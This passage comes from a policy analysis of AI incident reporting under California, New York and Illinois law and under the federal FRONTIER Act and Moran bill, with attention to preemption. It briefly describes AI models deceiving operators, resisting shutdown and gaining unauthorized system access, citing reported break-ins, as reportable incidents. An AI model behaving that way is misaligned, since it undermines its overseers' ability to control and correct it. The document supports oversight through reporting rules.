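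Federal officials also want incident reports. Hoefer recounts that in October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The voluntary federal guidance published that month set up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to three agencies. It calls for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, find root causes and write after-action reports, which would give officials far more information than a state form does. But Congress has not passed a law requiring any of this.

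### California's option to accept a federal report

Cal OES can accept a federal standard in place of the state's reporting rules, which could reduce duplication. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

A developer that wants to follow the federal standard in place of California's reporting rules declares this to Cal OES. After that, meeting the federal standard counts as complying with the state's rules, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. California's attorney general could therefore still sue a large developer that made this declaration and then missed the federal deadline. But the attorney general would have difficulty finding out about the missed deadline, because California, unlike New York, doesn't require a copy of each federal report. California could sensibly adopt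 New York's rule.

Letting a federal report substitute for state reports is useful only if Congress creates a federal duty to report and leaves the state laws in place. If Congress overrides the state duties, there are no state reports to replace.

### Sharing reports between states

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing secure platform for financial regulation. New York is a natural place to start because DIGIT belongs to the Department of Financial Services. Narayan is concerned about models that developers use only internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Officials in Ohio can't learn about such a model by using it, and their own state doesn't require anyone to tell them about it.

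Confidentiality is the main obstacle to sharing reports between states. New York exempts forwarded reports from its own freedom of information law, but it can't change Ohio's. If Ohio's public records law had no suitable exemption, a journalist there might be able to obtain a report that New York had kept secret. The two offices could sign a confidentiality agreement, but that wouldn't ordinarily override a state's records law. DIGIT would have to check each state's law before sending anything there.

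A platform for financial regulators may also send reports to the wrong officials. Bank supervisors would need permission to pass the reports on to their attorneys general, and neither Cal OES nor IEMA-OHS is a financial regulator. California could have trouble sharing its own reports with other states, because the "appropriate state agencies" to which Cal OES may forward reports are most naturally read as California's own.

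Wider sharing would also give developers more reason to be guarded, since every attorney general who receives a report is another official who might sue. Still, the proposal would help attorneys general start the joint investigations they often conduct, which can't begin until one of them knows that something has happened.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors.

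The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53 but drops the injury requirement from two of them. A developer would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model, even if nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would very likely have qualified as a loss of control if the models were above the computing threshold. Like the state laws, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so developers could still dispute whether milder cases count.

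Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The deadlines match those in Illinois. A developer would have 72 hours to report after forming a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and 24 hours to notify law enforcement of an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the warehouse example, the developer would call the police by February 3 and send one report to the Under Secretary by February 5.

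That report could be even shorter than a state one. The bill would require only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, although the Under Secretary could ask for more by regulation. The bill would charge large developers a fee to pay for a public registry, but it has no similar fee for reading incident reports.

Under this bill, any state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports that developers send to the Under Secretary, as well as the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. California's attorney general currently has no right to either, and Ohio's has no way to get them. An attorney general who opted in could also sue any frontier developer that failed to report, whatever its revenue. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A developer that hid an incident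 for a year could therefore face up to $365 million in penalties, compared with $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the concealment as one violation.

But the opt-in has several weaknesses. It depends on regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, so an unwilling official could perhaps block it by not writing them. The bill sets no deadline for passing reports on. A state attorney general would normally have to notify the US attorney general before suing, and if the federal government sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait, even if the federal case were weaker.

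The bill also leaves gaps in confidentiality. The Under Secretary must limit access to people with a specific need to know, but the bill's exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act covers only independent assessments of the largest developers. Officials would have to rely on the act's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information, to withhold incident reports. The bill does not address state records laws, so a copy in the Ohio attorney general's files would raise the same problem as a copy from New York. It also does not limit the use of a report as evidence against the developer.

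### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Despite the word "new", this seems to cover existing duties, because the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. The sponsors' own summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would override.

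Attorneys general would keep some of the tools they rely on. The ban covers reports *by a developer*, so states could probably keep their public reporting channels and their protections for employees who go to the attorney general. It also doesn't apply to generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. California could still sue OpenAI under state nuisance and unfair competition laws, but it could no longer base a claim on a failure to file an SB 53 report.

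The ban is broader than the federal duty that would replace the state ones. Developers would have to report incidents to the federal government only if they involved frontier models, while states would lose the power to require reports about *any* AI model. One of the models in Anthropic's accidental break-ins was below the frontier threshold. Neither the federal government nor any state could require a developer to report an incident involving only such a model. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

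The bill sets no later start date for the ban, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting channel. For up to six months, the states could not enforce their duties and developers would have nowhere to send the federal report. Legislators could easily fix this by delaying the ban until the channel opens.

### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

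Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, took a different approach in a bill he introduced on June 25, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models to cover, giving particular weight to their capabilities. Developers would have to report within seven days of when they knew, or reasonably believed, that a reportable event had occurred, so the report in the warehouse example would be due by February 9. The Secretary would have to require faster reports when there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and follow-up reports as new facts emerged.

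The bill covers much more than the state laws do. A model's attempt to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems could trigger a report even if nobody was hurt. So could the discovery that a model can materially help with cyberattacks or weapons. The bill also covers near misses that would have posed a serious risk, if only luck or an outsider's actions prevented the harm, but not those that the developer's own safeguards caught. This exclusion is sensible because a near miss is less alarming when a safeguard worked than when the harm was avoided by chance.

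The Moran bill would protect the reports much as CIRCIA does. Nobody could use a report against the developer that filed it except to enforce the reporting duty, but an attorney general could still use facts obtained independently. The bill would also exempt the information from state as well as federal records laws.

The bill would give state attorneys general no role. The Secretary could share reports with other agencies, but the bill defines "agency" using a federal statute that covers only federal bodies. The Secretary would have to inform congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees of the most urgent reports within 48 hours, a duty that PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) highlights.

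The bill has no clause overriding state reporting duties, so Commerce would become a fifth recipient alongside the four state offices. A developer that sent the same account to Commerce and to the Illinois attorney general might argue that the federal protection also covered the Illinois copy. Illinois would answer that it had received its copy independently, under its own law. Illinois has the better argument, but Congress could prevent the dispute by adding one sentence to the bill.

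### Should federal law override the state duties?

The Trump administration has for some time wanted preemption of state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override them. According to CSIS, Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws.

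The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say one national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. For incident reporting, the best version of this argument is that few people are qualified to read the reports, and three states will be competing to hire them. A national office could also compare every developer's reports, and it could more easily bring in intelligence agencies if a foreign government stole a model's weights. The burden on developers is a weaker argument, because sending four similar pages is little work.

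These are good reasons for a federal office but weaker reasons for forbidding state reports, because a federal office could receive every report and send copies to the states.

One argument against preemption is that it would stop states from adapting their reporting rules. Within months of the summer's break-ins, California's advisers recommended expanding incident reporting, and the Legislature could act on that in 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, only Congress could widen the definition of an incident. CSIS describes the states as test beds whose experience should inform a federal law. Two of the three state reporting duties haven't started, so it would be odd to preempt them before they have produced any results.

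Preemption would also leave the country dependent on one official, whom the administration could remove at will. If the Under Secretary neglected the reports, no state could require its own. State attorneys general who opted in would be a partial safeguard, if the regulations allowed it.

On incident reporting alone, the trade in the FRONTIER Act might still be worthwhile. The states would give up three narrow duties, and their attorneys general would gain access to reports under a much broader one. But the bill would need a guaranteed opt-in, a delayed ban, and freedom for states to cover the smaller models it leaves out. An expiry date would also help, since the bill's preemption has none. A June discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year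 preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with no cosponsors. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

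The next Congress may be more willing to act. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says its members have shown an appetite for heavy AI regulation, but notes that a president who prefers a light touch could veto any bill. If the current Congress doesn't pass the two bills, they will expire when its term ends on January 3, 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois reporting duties take effect, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
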